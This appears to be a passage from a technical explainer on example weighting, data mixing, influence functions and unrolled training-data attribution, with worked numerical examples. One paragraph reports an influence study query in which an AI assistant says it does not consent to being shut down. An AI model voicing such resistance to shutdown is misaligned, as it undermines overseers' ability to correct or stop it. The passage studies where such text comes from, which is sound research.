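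In *Importance Tempering*, Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022) extend the scale factor to homogeneous deep networks and to groups other than classes. They prove that a group with factor f must reach a score of at least 1/f in the margin problem that training approaches. As with the earlier results for deep networks, training may not reach the best solution. They recommend a factor proportional to the square root of group size, so a class with a hundredth as many examples must reach a score ten times as high. On CIFAR-10 with five of the ten classes cut to a hundredth of their size, this raised accuracy on the worst class from 21.5% with ordinary training to 57.2%.

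The comparison by Wang and colleagues on cats and dogs fits the theory less well. After tuning, logit adjustment reached 66.9%, although in theory its effect should fade, while scale factors alone reached 60.2%, no better than cross-entropy. The vector-scaling loss reached 69.3% and the polynomial loss 67.3%. One possible explanation is that training ended before the effect of the shift had faded, since the shift they selected was three times the usual size. The vector-scaling loss also depended heavily on tuning, reaching only 58.6% with settings from the range its inventors had suggested.

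Correcting for class imbalance twice can lower accuracy on common classes more than it raises accuracy on rare ones. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports that, on a 100-class image dataset, adding class-balanced resampling to logit adjustment raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered it on the most common classes from 62.4% to 48.7%.

### Data the model cannot fit

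Weights keep their effect when a model cannot fit every example, either because it is too small for the data or because identical inputs have conflicting labels.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study a common intermediate case, in which practitioners keep most of a trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer on new data. Let δ be the number of inputs to that layer divided by the number of examples, and let p be the rare class's share of the examples. For squared loss and two bell-shaped clusters, their formula for the weight that gives both classes the same error simplifies to

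weight on the rare class = (2(1 − p) − δ)/(2p − δ)

With unlimited data, δ is zero and the formula gives the usual ratio of class sizes. If p = 0.2, that ratio is 4, but at δ = 0.2 the weight needed to equalise the errors is 7. This weight grows without limit as δ approaches 0.4, and beyond that point no weight equalises the errors. This links the classical theory to the vanishing result, because weights still work but must be larger as the model gets closer to fitting every example. In tests on photographs, the best weight also increased with fewer examples.

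Weights may also be unnecessary when inputs are distributed differently in training and use. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Shimodaira (2000) that unweighted estimation is best in large samples if the model can represent the true relation between input and output. The case for weights is stronger when it cannot, and Kimura and Hino report that this also holds for some flexible models without a fixed number of parameters.

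### Language models

A large language model trains on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, and the same words can continue in many ways, so training does not bring the loss to zero. The share of each source in the text therefore acts as a weight, applied by resampling. Some of this weighting is accidental, because each extra copy of a passage gives it more weight. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) cites evidence that 3–14% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in datasets such as Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, belong to text that appears almost identically in several documents.

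In *DataFlex*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing each source's share of the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, from scratch on 6 billion tokens from seven sources. One run kept the natural proportions, including 54% from Common Crawl and 4% code from GitHub. A second used proportions chosen in advance by a method called DoReMi, and a third used ODM, which adjusts the proportions during training.

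Performance was measured by log perplexity, the average loss per token. DoReMi lowered it from 4.28 to 4.11 on Common Crawl but raised it from 2.64 to 3.42 on code. ODM lowered it from 3.51 to 2.90 on scientific papers. Overall log perplexity changed much less, from 4.22 to 4.13 with DoReMi and to 4.24 with ODM. The proportions mainly affected which kinds of text the model predicted well.

The experiment shows little about abilities, because scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were between 25.3% and 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Liang and colleagues also trained on 30 billion tokens, and there ODM reduced the loss on code from 3.16 to 2.26. But with natural proportions, the loss on code, scientific papers and books was higher than in the smaller run. More training would not normally cause this, so the larger run is weaker evidence about the size of the effect.

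They also tested weights that directly multiply the loss during fine-tuning. After 200 steps, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on examples weighted based on their loss scored 72.2% on MMLU, compared with 69.5% for a model trained on randomly selected examples. The run was too short to show whether the effect would last.

Models can also respond abruptly to a change in data proportions. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) examined how models learn facts from a small, information-rich source mixed with web text. Accuracy on those facts stayed at zero as the source's share rose, then increased sharply past a threshold that depended on model size. The same small change in the source's weight may therefore have a large effect on one model and no measurable effect on a model of another size.

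### When discarding examples works better

Subsampling gives some examples a weight of exactly zero, so they no longer constrain the boundary. Suppose two classes have bell-shaped distributions centred at −5 and +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first class has 10,000 examples and the second has 100. The most extreme of 10,000 draws is typically about 3.85 standard deviations from the centre, compared with 2.5 for 100 draws. The innermost points are therefore near −1.15 and 2.5, which puts the maximum-margin boundary near 0.7, too close to the smaller class. Positive weights cannot correct this, but keeping only 100 examples from the larger class puts the boundary at 0 on average.

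According to Stromberg and colleagues, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2023) analysed extreme points in this way and found that, for several kinds of distribution, subsampling can reduce the error on the class that the model classifies less accurately.

The hair-colour task of Wang and colleagues shows how much subsampling can help. Its training data contained four groups, defined by hair colour and sex, with 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 images. Training with cross-entropy reached 43.1% accuracy on the worst group, with or without weights. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest left about 4% of the images but raised worst-group accuracy to 72.1%, with a large standard error of 8.6 points. Average accuracy also rose, from 79.6% to 82.3%. On cats and dogs, however, subsampling reached 58.5%, no better than ordinary training. Subsampling probably helped only on the hair-colour task because balancing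 the four groups made sex useless for predicting hair colour, while discarding cats removed no misleading clue.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) also found subsampling more stable than reweighting, whose results sometimes got worse over long training. It cautions that the benchmarks may be solvable with little data, in which case discarding examples would hurt performance less on them than it usually does.

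When the model cannot separate the classes, reweighting does better than subsampling because it keeps all the data. In Stromberg and colleagues' model, with p = 0.2, δ = 0.2 and cluster centres four standard deviations apart, their formulas give an error of 5.5% in each class with the best weight and 9.1% with subsampling.

### Does weighting fail in deep learning?

The claim that weighting "does not work" in deep learning can mean either that the weights don't change the network or that they change it without improving it. The results showing that the effect of weights vanishes concern only the first meaning, and only apply to networks that can fit all their data and train for long enough. Even in those networks, a lack of effect need not mean poor performance on rare cases. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) points out that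 long training with equal weights can sometimes make up for imbalance by reducing the loss everywhere.

Weights can also have a clear effect and still do harm. Ionescu (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated 3,000 datasets in which 7–14% of people had the event to be predicted, and applied reweighting to six kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to neural networks, to make error rates more equal between two groups. When the group with more events was a minority, the share of its events that the classifiers missed rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. About three-quarters of the improvement in equality came from this increase rather than from better predictions for the other group. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so checking it would not have revealed the harm.

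## Influence functions: the derivative at the end of training

We can measure how an example's weight affects a network by changing the weight and retraining, but doing this for each of a million examples takes a million training runs. Influence functions estimate these effects from one trained network. The estimates are exact for very small changes in weight in simple models, but researchers have disagreed about how well they work in neural networks and about what they estimate there.

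### Deriving the formula

Suppose that training has found the parameters θ\* that minimise the weighted loss L(θ, w). The gradient is zero at a minimum:

w₁∇ℓ₁(θ\*) + w₂∇ℓ₂(θ\*) + … + wₙ∇ℓₙ(θ\*) = 0

If we change wᵢ slightly, the minimum moves, and the gradient has to be zero at the new minimum too. The derivative of the left-hand side with respect to wᵢ is therefore also zero. This derivative has two parts. The term wᵢ∇ℓᵢ contributes ∇ℓᵢ(θ\*), and the movement of the minimum contributes the Hessian H multiplied by dθ\*/dwᵢ:

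∇ℓᵢ(θ\*) + H × dθ\*/dwᵢ = 0

dθ\*/dwᵢ = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ\*)

By the chain rule, the effect on an output φ, such as the loss on a test example, is

dφ/dwᵢ = −∇φ(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ\*)

The last factor, the example's gradient, gives the strength and direction of the example's pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the parameters. The change is small in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving that way would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, and larger where the loss is flat. The first factor describes how much this change affects the output. If φ is a test loss, a positive result means that giving the example more weight makes the test prediction worse.

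For example, suppose a model predicts θx and has three training examples (x, y): (1, 3), (2, 3) and (3, 7). Ridge regression adds a penalty on large parameters, here ½θ², to the squared losses ½(θx − y)². The Hessian is 1 + 4 + 9 from the examples plus 1 from the penalty, or 15, and the minimum is at θ = 30/15 = 2. The model then predicts 6 for the third example instead of 7, so the gradient of that example's loss is (6 − 7) × 3 = −3, and the derivative of θ with respect to its weight is 3/15 = 0.2. The prediction at x = 4 is 4θ, so the third example's influence on it is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

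Removing the third example lowers the prediction by 2, from 8 to 6. As with the mean, the derivative underestimates the change, estimating it as 0.8, and dividing by one minus the leverage gives the exact value. This example supplies 9 of the 15 units of curvature, so its leverage is 0.6, and 0.8/(1 − 0.6) = 2.

The formula also agrees with the earlier result that weights lose their effect when a model fits all its data under squared loss. In that case every example's gradient is zero, so every influence is zero, whatever matrix we use for the inverse. Removing an example can still change the model, even though the derivative is zero.

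### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that θ\* is the only minimum, that training has reached it, and that the Hessian is invertible. Ridge regression meets all three conditions, but neural networks usually don't.

A large network can fit its training data with many different sets of parameters, and which set it reaches depends on where training starts. The influence function formula describes how the current minimum shifts when the data changes, but training from scratch on the changed data may lead to a different minimum.

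Practitioners also often stop training before it converges, to save computation or avoid overfitting. When the network can separate the training data, no finite parameters minimize the cross-entropy loss. In both cases the gradient is not zero at the final parameters, so the first equation of the derivation is false.

The Hessian has no inverse if the loss is completely flat in some direction, which is common when parameters outnumber examples. Away from a minimum, the curvature can also be negative in some directions, and the formula then moves the parameters the wrong way along them.

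Differentiating through the whole training run avoids these assumptions at a higher cost. Most researchers have instead kept the formula and modified the Hessian.

### Koh and Liang, and the reports of fragility

Koh and Liang (2017) brought influence functions from robust statistics into deep learning. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022), Koh and Liang used iterative methods that never construct the Hessian. They also added a positive number λ, called damping, to each entry on the Hessian's diagonal to make every curvature positive. They used influence functions to explain predictions, find mislabelled examples and design data poisoning attacks, which harm a model by altering its training data.

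Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining neural networks and found that they often disagreed. The estimates' accuracy varied with the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the method of approximating the inverse, and the choice of test example. They concluded that influence estimates in deep networks are often "fragile" and "erroneous".

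Because of this poor agreement, many researchers judged influence methods by whether they could find deliberately mislabelled examples. Bae and colleagues object that such tests are too indirect to guide improvements. To tell whether a better algorithm gives a better estimate, we need to know what the algorithm is supposed to estimate.

### A different question

Bae and colleagues argue that the usual calculation approximates the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If training ended at parameters θˢ, whether or not it had converged, the PBRF for example m is the θ that minimises

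D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ − εℓₘ(θ) + ½λ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The number ε is the amount by which we lower the example's weight, so ε = 1 corresponds to removal. (They average the losses where this version adds them, which only changes the scale of ε and λ.) Each Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the output y on example i has moved from its value yˢ at the end of training:

Dᵢ = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ)

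For squared loss, this is ½(y − yˢ)², which doesn't depend on the correct answer. The first group of terms therefore penalises changes in the network's outputs. The middle term rewards a higher loss on example m, and the last term penalises changes in the network's parameters. In effect, the PBRF describes how the network would change if we made it forget one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were.

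When ε is 0, the solution is θˢ, even if training stopped early. If training in the ridge example stopped at θ = 1, retraining to convergence without the first example would give θ = 1.93, an increase of 0.93. This increase comes from the extra training, because training to convergence on all three examples would have raised θ to 2. The PBRF with λ = 1 gives θ = 0.86, a fall of 0.14, and the influence formula at θ = 1 estimates a fall of 0.13.

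Bae and colleagues divide the difference between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

1. The **warm-start gap** is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the current parameters.
2. The **proximity gap** comes from damping, which acts as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters.
3. The **non-convergence gap** is the effect of further training, as in the ridge example.
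4. The **linearisation error** comes from extrapolating a derivative to a full removal.
5. The **solver error** comes from approximating the inverse.

The first three parts separate the PBRF from retraining, and the last two separate the influence estimate from the PBRF. To measure the five parts, Bae and colleagues trained each network on its full dataset, retrained it 20 times, each time leaving out a different random example, and compared the networks' outputs on the training data. For logistic regression with an L2 penalty, all five were small. For fully connected networks, an autoencoder, convolutional networks and a small transformer, the first three dominated. The other two were at least ten times smaller for most networks. In the transformer, which they trained for only 10 epochs, the non-convergence gap was the largest part.

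They also used each method to calculate how removing an example changes the loss on test images of handwritten digits. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence estimates and each alternative.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from current parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
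| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

If each correlation is based on 20 removals, any value between about −0.44 and 0.44 could easily be due to chance. All of the correlations with retraining from scratch are within that range, while all of the correlations with the PBRF are outside it.

The good agreement with the PBRF depends partly on damping. In their tests on a fully connected network, more damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. The estimate was therefore closer to the PBRF, but the PBRF was further from the result of retraining. The definition of the PBRF also includes the damping value λ, so researchers who choose different values are estimating different quantities.

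Whether the substitution matters depends on how influence functions are used. Bae and colleagues point out that finding mislabelled examples doesn't require an exact prediction of retraining. But agreement with the PBRF does not support the claim that a model would not have produced some output without a particular book in its training data, because that claim is about retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, explicitly interprets influence as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, rather than as a prediction of retraining without it.

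### Approximating the inverse

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter, so it has 10¹⁸ entries for a network with a billion parameters. Researchers combine several approximations to avoid building or inverting it.

The first is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix:

G = J₁ᵀC₁J₁ + J₂ᵀC₂J₂ + … + JₙᵀCₙJₙ

Here Jᵢ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and Cᵢ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. G keeps the curvature of the loss but treats the network as linear around its current parameters. For squared loss and cross-entropy, G never has negative curvature, but its curvature can be zero in some directions, so the usual formula uses G + λI, where I is the identity matrix.

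Damping has the most effect in flat directions. Suppose an example's gradient has a component of 1 along each of two directions, one with curvature 100 and the other with curvature 0.01. Without damping, the formula gives a parameter change of 0.01 along the first and 100 along the second. With λ = 0.1, the changes are about 0.01 and 9. When λ is very large, the score reduces to the similarity between the two gradients, with no correction for curvature (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026, *Steering by Influence*).

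We also need only the product of the inverse with the gradient of the output, ∇φ, not the inverse itself. Once we have this product, its dot product with each training example's gradient gives that example's influence. LiSSA, one of the methods that Koh and Liang used, finds the product by repeated small corrections. Each correction takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate answer can require thousands of them.

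LiSSA converges slowly in flat directions, where the curvature is small. With a step size α of 0.5, its underlying series is 99.9% of the way to the right answer after 10 steps in a direction with curvature 1, but only 39% of the way after 1,000 steps in a direction with curvature 0.001. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that stopping after J steps is roughly equivalent to adding extra damping of 1/(αJ), so a user who stops early in effect increases λ unintentionally.

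Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) instead gives G a simpler structure. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for each connection is the activation at its input multiplied by an error signal at its output. K-FAC treats activations and error signals as independent and ignores interactions between layers. The part of G for one layer then becomes the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, in which every entry of one multiplies every entry of the other. Inverting this part of G only requires inverting the two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this part of G has 10¹² entries, while the two small matrices have only a million each.

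The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one from data. Damping then just adds λ to each measured curvature. The calculations that take the most compute happen once per network, and each new query needs only matrix multiplications.

TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. This produces a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients, so the matrix to invert is small. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), TRAK draws on the theory of very wide networks and uses a small number of trained models.

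Zhu and Cangelosi also argue that EK-FAC has a much smaller error than LiSSA in large models, but their analysis assumes that EK-FAC finds exactly the right directions and is wrong only about the curvature along them. It therefore leaves out the errors from ignoring interactions between layers and assuming independence within them. LiSSA can approach the exact answer if we run it for long enough, while EK-FAC's error stays the same.

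### Language models with up to 52 billion parameters

EK-FAC made it possible to apply influence functions to large language models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on four models of 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest network in earlier work had 300 million. For each query, made up of a prompt and a completion, they looked for the 512-token training sequences that would most increase the log-probability of the completion if added to the training data. They treated the attention layers as fixed and counted only changes in the multilayer perceptron layers, which contain most of a transformer's parameters.

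Computing the gradient of every training sequence would have taken as much compute as pretraining, even with a fast way to compute the inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore used two kinds of search. One kept only the 10,000 sequences that overlapped most with the query in distinctive words, which favours matches in wording. The other scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences and used each gradient for many queries.

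In one query, an AI assistant says that it does not consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but were otherwise unrelated. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequences included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer is reluctant to part from its crew, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Across many queries, the influential sequences for larger models resembled the query more in theme than in wording.

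The influence was spread unevenly over many sequences. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. An influence of 1 would mean that adding one copy of the sequence multiplies the completion's probability by about 2.7. In eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, no sequence reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1, which would raise the probability by about 10%. They infer that the models learned these completions from many examples together.

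They also found that a sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", a sentence that mentions George Washington before his office should therefore have little influence.

Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the PBRF on small networks, using 500 training examples for each, and on the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and better than a plain dot product of gradients. They did not compare EK-FAC with retraining, which would have taken too much compute, or with the PBRF in the larger models. The pattern of increasing abstraction therefore rests on estimates that they tested for accuracy only at the smallest of the four model sizes.

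Sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens often looked irrelevant, and Grosse and colleagues usually left them out of the examples they showed. They could not tell whether this influence was real or an error. They also searched only part of the training data. Very high scores are rare but much larger than typical ones, so the unsearched part probably contains sequences with more influence than any they found.

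### Tests against retraining

A more accurate inverse does not necessarily give more useful influence scores. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) notes that the scores may tolerate some errors in the curvature but be very sensitive to others. Wang and colleagues tested this with ASTRA, a method that starts from EK-FAC's answer and improves it with further iterations. Because EK-FAC already roughly identifies the flat directions, ASTRA can take larger steps along them, and it usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations.

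They measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They chose 100 random halves of the training set, retrained on each half with several seeds, and recorded the average output on a test example for each half. The influence method predicts this output from the sum of the influences of the examples in the half. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs. For GPT-2, a small language model, the test required fine-tuning 1,000 models.

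ASTRA achieved an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings. Averaging its scores over networks trained with different seeds often raised this to 0.6. ASTRA's improvement over EK-FAC was largest for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where averaged scores reached an LDS of 0.6 with ASTRA but only 0.25 with EK-FAC. This may be because EK-FAC needs additional assumptions for convolutional layers.

Wang and colleagues also restricted the calculation to directions with high curvature, and the LDS fell substantially. The flat directions they left out carry much of the useful information, and stopping LiSSA early suppresses them. This helps explain why influence estimates had seemed unreliable in some earlier comparisons, where LiSSA sometimes did worse than a plain dot product.

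An LDS of 0.5 is compatible with the near-zero correlations that Bae and colleagues found because the two tests differ. Removing half of the data changes a network much more than removing one example, and averaging over seeds removes much of the random variation between runs. Influence functions can therefore rank large changes to a dataset fairly well even if they cannot predict the result of removing a single example from one training run. Other methods try to avoid the inverse altogether. For example, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, 2025) replaces it with sampling.

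Results for language models are more mixed. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They selected test questions that the model answered correctly only when trained with those sentences, so the sentences had evidently made a difference. They then counted how many of the 10 sentences with the highest influence scores were among those removed.

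For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top 10 sentences contained the relevant construction. The best figure was 51% for two other constructions and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, at best 35% of the top 10 mentioned both halves of the fact in a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, and 26% in one trained on Wikipedia. These rates are far above chance, because such sentences are a tiny share of the millions searched. K-FAC did best on grammar, while TrackStar, which uses compressed gradients and a simpler estimate of curvature, did best on facts. Gradient similarity without a curvature correction was consistently the weakest.

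BM25, a standard search method that only matches words, found the right sentences for reflexives 100% of the time. It equalled the best influence method on one other construction and did worse on the rest. The influence methods were scored on a favourable version of the test, which ranked sentences by how much more they influenced the right answer than a wrong one. A user who has only the model's output cannot make this comparison. For reflexives and for words such as "anymore", the influence methods worked well only with this comparison.

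In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for a fact mentioned only one half of it, such as Paris without France. Fragments without a verb, such as a place name and a date, made up 22% of the top-ranked sentences. Most of these fragments also named something in the fact, so the two groups overlap. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives very short sentences more importance. This problem comes from how they computed the scores, so it doesn't count against influence functions in general.

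They also report negative results from earlier studies of facts. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that TrackStar was worse than BM25 at retrieving sentences that state a fact. Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found a supporting document among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. But a sentence that states a fact may not be the one the model learned it from, so we can't tell from these studies alone whether the influence scores were wrong.

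Retraining without the relevant sentences only partly solves this problem. Removing them lowered accuracy on facts by less than 4 percentage points, so the models could still answer most of the questions they had answered correctly before. They may have learned these facts from related sentences or from wording that the filter missed. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained with only one seed, so some of the answers that seemed to depend on the removed sentences may have changed by chance.

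## Differentiating through the whole training run

Influence functions use only the parameters at the end of training and assume that these minimise the loss. Unrolling instead follows the effect of an example's weight through every training step. For a fixed starting point and data order, it gives the correct derivative even if training stopped early or the loss has many minima. However, it needs the parameters from every step.

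### From one step to the next

An example weight affects each step of SGD in two ways. If the example is in the minibatch, the weight multiplies its gradient. The weight has also changed the parameters from which the step starts, unless this is the example's first appearance. Let dₜ be the derivative of the parameters after t steps with respect to wᵢ. Differentiating the update rule gives

dₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)dₜ − η∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)

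Here Hₜ is the Hessian of the weighted minibatch loss at step t, and the last term appears only when the minibatch contains example i. The starting value d₀ is zero because the starting parameters don't depend on the example weights.

Take the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 again, with loss ½(θ − x)² on each. Start at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 and use all four numbers in every step. The Hessian is 4, so each step multiplies the existing derivative by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. For the weight of the 10, the first two steps are:

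1. The four gradients add up to −16, so θ₁ = 1.6. The gradient for the 10 is −10, so d₁ = 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.
2. The gradients now add up to −9.6, so θ₂ = 2.56. The gradient for the 10 is −8.4, so d₂ = 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 8.4 = 1.44.

We can check this by raising the weight to 1.01 and repeating both steps. The result is 2.5744, an increase of 0.0144.

If training continues, the derivative rises to about 1.65 and then settles at 1.5, the value the influence function gives at the minimum. If training stops after two steps, the influence formula gives (10 − 2.56)/4 = 1.86 instead of the correct 1.44.

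The calculation also shows why the timing of an example matters. The first step contributed 1 to the derivative, but the second step reduced this contribution to 0.6. Later steps soon erase the effect of earlier ones in directions where the loss curves steeply, but the effect persists in flat directions.

Unrolling also reproduces the earlier result that the derivative goes to zero for linear models that fit all their data under squared loss. As the errors shrink, each new step's contribution to the derivative goes to zero, and later steps erase the earlier contributions.

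### Working backwards

The recursion above follows one example weight, so a million examples would need a million recursions. We usually want the effect of every example weight on a single output, and we can get this by working backwards. Let aₜ be the derivative of the output with respect to the parameters after t steps. Starting from the end of training, we calculate

aₜ = (I − ηHₜ)aₜ₊₁

and add −ηaₜ₊₁ᵀ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ) to the total for each example i in that step's minibatch.

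In the two-step example, the output is θ₂ itself, so a₂ = 1 and a₁ = 0.6. For each number x, the second step contributes 0.1(x − 1.6) to the derivative with respect to its weight, and the first contributes 0.06x. A single backward pass gives all four derivatives, which are 0, 0.16, 0.32 and 1.44 for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10.

The backward pass needs the parameters from every training step, in reverse order. The obvious solution is to store them all. A network with a billion parameters trained with Adam has a state of three billion numbers, because Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter. At four bytes per number, each state takes up 12 gigabytes, and 10,000 steps take up 120 terabytes. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest network to which anyone had applied exact unrolling had only 300,000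 parameters.

### Approximating the run with a few segments

Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, avoids storing every step by dividing training into a few segments. Within each segment, it assumes that the average gradient and Hessian stay constant and that their random variation is independent from step to step. These assumptions give a simple formula for the effect of a whole segment.

Suppose a segment has K steps with learning rate η. In a direction with curvature σ, the segment multiplies the existing derivative by about e^(−ηKσ). The example's own gradients during the segment add an amount proportional to

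(1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ

When the curvature σ is high, SOURCE's expression is close to 1/σ, as in the undamped influence formula. When the curvature is low, it is close to ηK, because the parameters can move only a limited distance in K steps. The damped formula 1/(σ + λ) behaves similarly if λ = 1/(ηK). For example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, λ is 0.1. In a direction with curvature 0.01, SOURCE's expression gives 9.5 and the damped formula gives 9.1, while the undamped formula gives 100.

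Damping began as a way to make the Hessian invertible, but here it represents the limited length of training. Influence functions are roughly SOURCE with one segment.

In their main experiments, Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints, divided training into three segments and approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. This takes about six times as much compute as influence functions with EK-FAC. The segments can also match separate stages of training. If a network trains on one dataset and then on another, SOURCE can estimate how an example from the first affects the final network. Influence functions can't separate the stages, so users have to pool the two datasets.

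### Recomputing the run exactly

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces REPLAY, which saves memory without approximating the derivative. If training is deterministic, we can recover any discarded state by rerunning training from an earlier saved one. For instance, saving every second state halves the storage, but we then have to recompute the other states.

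REPLAY applies this idea repeatedly. It splits the run into k segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It then splits the last segment into k smaller ones in the same way, and continues until it has k consecutive states in memory. After working backwards through these, it deletes them and recomputes the states before them.

For a run of T steps, the number of states in memory is proportional to k log_k T, and training is run 1 + log_k T times. With T = 10,000 and k = 10, memory holds about 40 states instead of 10,000, and training is run five times instead of once. The 120 terabytes in the earlier example would shrink to about 480 gigabytes. The computation also includes differentiating through each step, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary gradient calculation.

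A metagradient is a derivative computed through the whole training run with respect to a choice made before training. The choice can be the example weights or something that doesn't appear in the loss, such as the learning rate. The inverse-Hessian formula cannot handle choices that don't appear in the loss.

### Scoring the predictions

Researchers usually test these methods with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the outputs a method predicts and the actual outputs after retraining on random subsets of the data. For networks, they average the score over many test examples.

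The two-step example is small enough to show every pair of numbers that could be removed. For each pair, the table gives the value of θ₂ after removing the pair and repeating the two steps, alongside the predictions from unrolling and from the influence formula at θ₂.

| Pair removed | Actual | Unrolling | Influence formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.34 | 2.40 | 3.09 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.16 | 2.24 | 2.84 |
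| 2 and 3 | 1.98 | 2.08 | 2.59 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| 2 and 10 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 3 and 10 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Both methods rank the six pairs correctly, so both have an LDS of 1. Swapping two neighbouring pairs in the ranking would lower the LDS to 0.94. The influence formula predicts that removing examples 1 and 2 raises θ₂ from 2.56 to 3.09, but removing them lowers it to 2.34. The LDS doesn't detect this error because every subset has the same size, so adding a constant to every example's score leaves the ranking unchanged. A high LDS therefore shows that a method can compare subsets, but not that it predicts the size or even the direction of a change.

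The LDS also depends on how much data the test removes and whether it averages the retrained models' outputs over seeds. Bae and colleagues mostly removed half the data and averaged over 5 to 100 retrained models per subset. With checkpoints from one training run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than influence functions, TRAK and two simpler methods on tasks that included image classification and language modelling. When they averaged each method's scores over ten runs, SOURCE was still best on every task except CIFAR-10.

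SOURCE had a clearer advantage where influence functions' assumptions fail. In one test, networks trained for only three epochs on data that included corrupted labels or target values. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, which compares gradients at saved checkpoints without using curvature. But when the test removed only one example, the correlations dropped sharply for every method.

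### MAGIC and the fixed seed

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, uses REPLAY to calculate the exact derivative of an output with respect to every example weight. To predict the output after retraining without some examples, they subtract those examples' derivatives from the original output. The original and retrained networks share the same seed.

In tests on a ResNet-9 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC predicted how removing random sets of 1% of the training images (500 out of 50,000) would affect the loss on test images. Its predictions had an average LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method tested. When Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, was fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the actual values of the loss well, which the LDS doesn't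 measure.

Fixing the seed makes such accuracy possible, because no method can use the example weights to predict variation that comes from the seed. But the result then applies only to the network trained with that seed. To describe the training procedure in general, we would have to repeat the calculation for several seeds and average the results. The comparison also keeps every remaining example in its original place in the data order, whereas retraining on a smaller dataset would normally change the minibatches as well.

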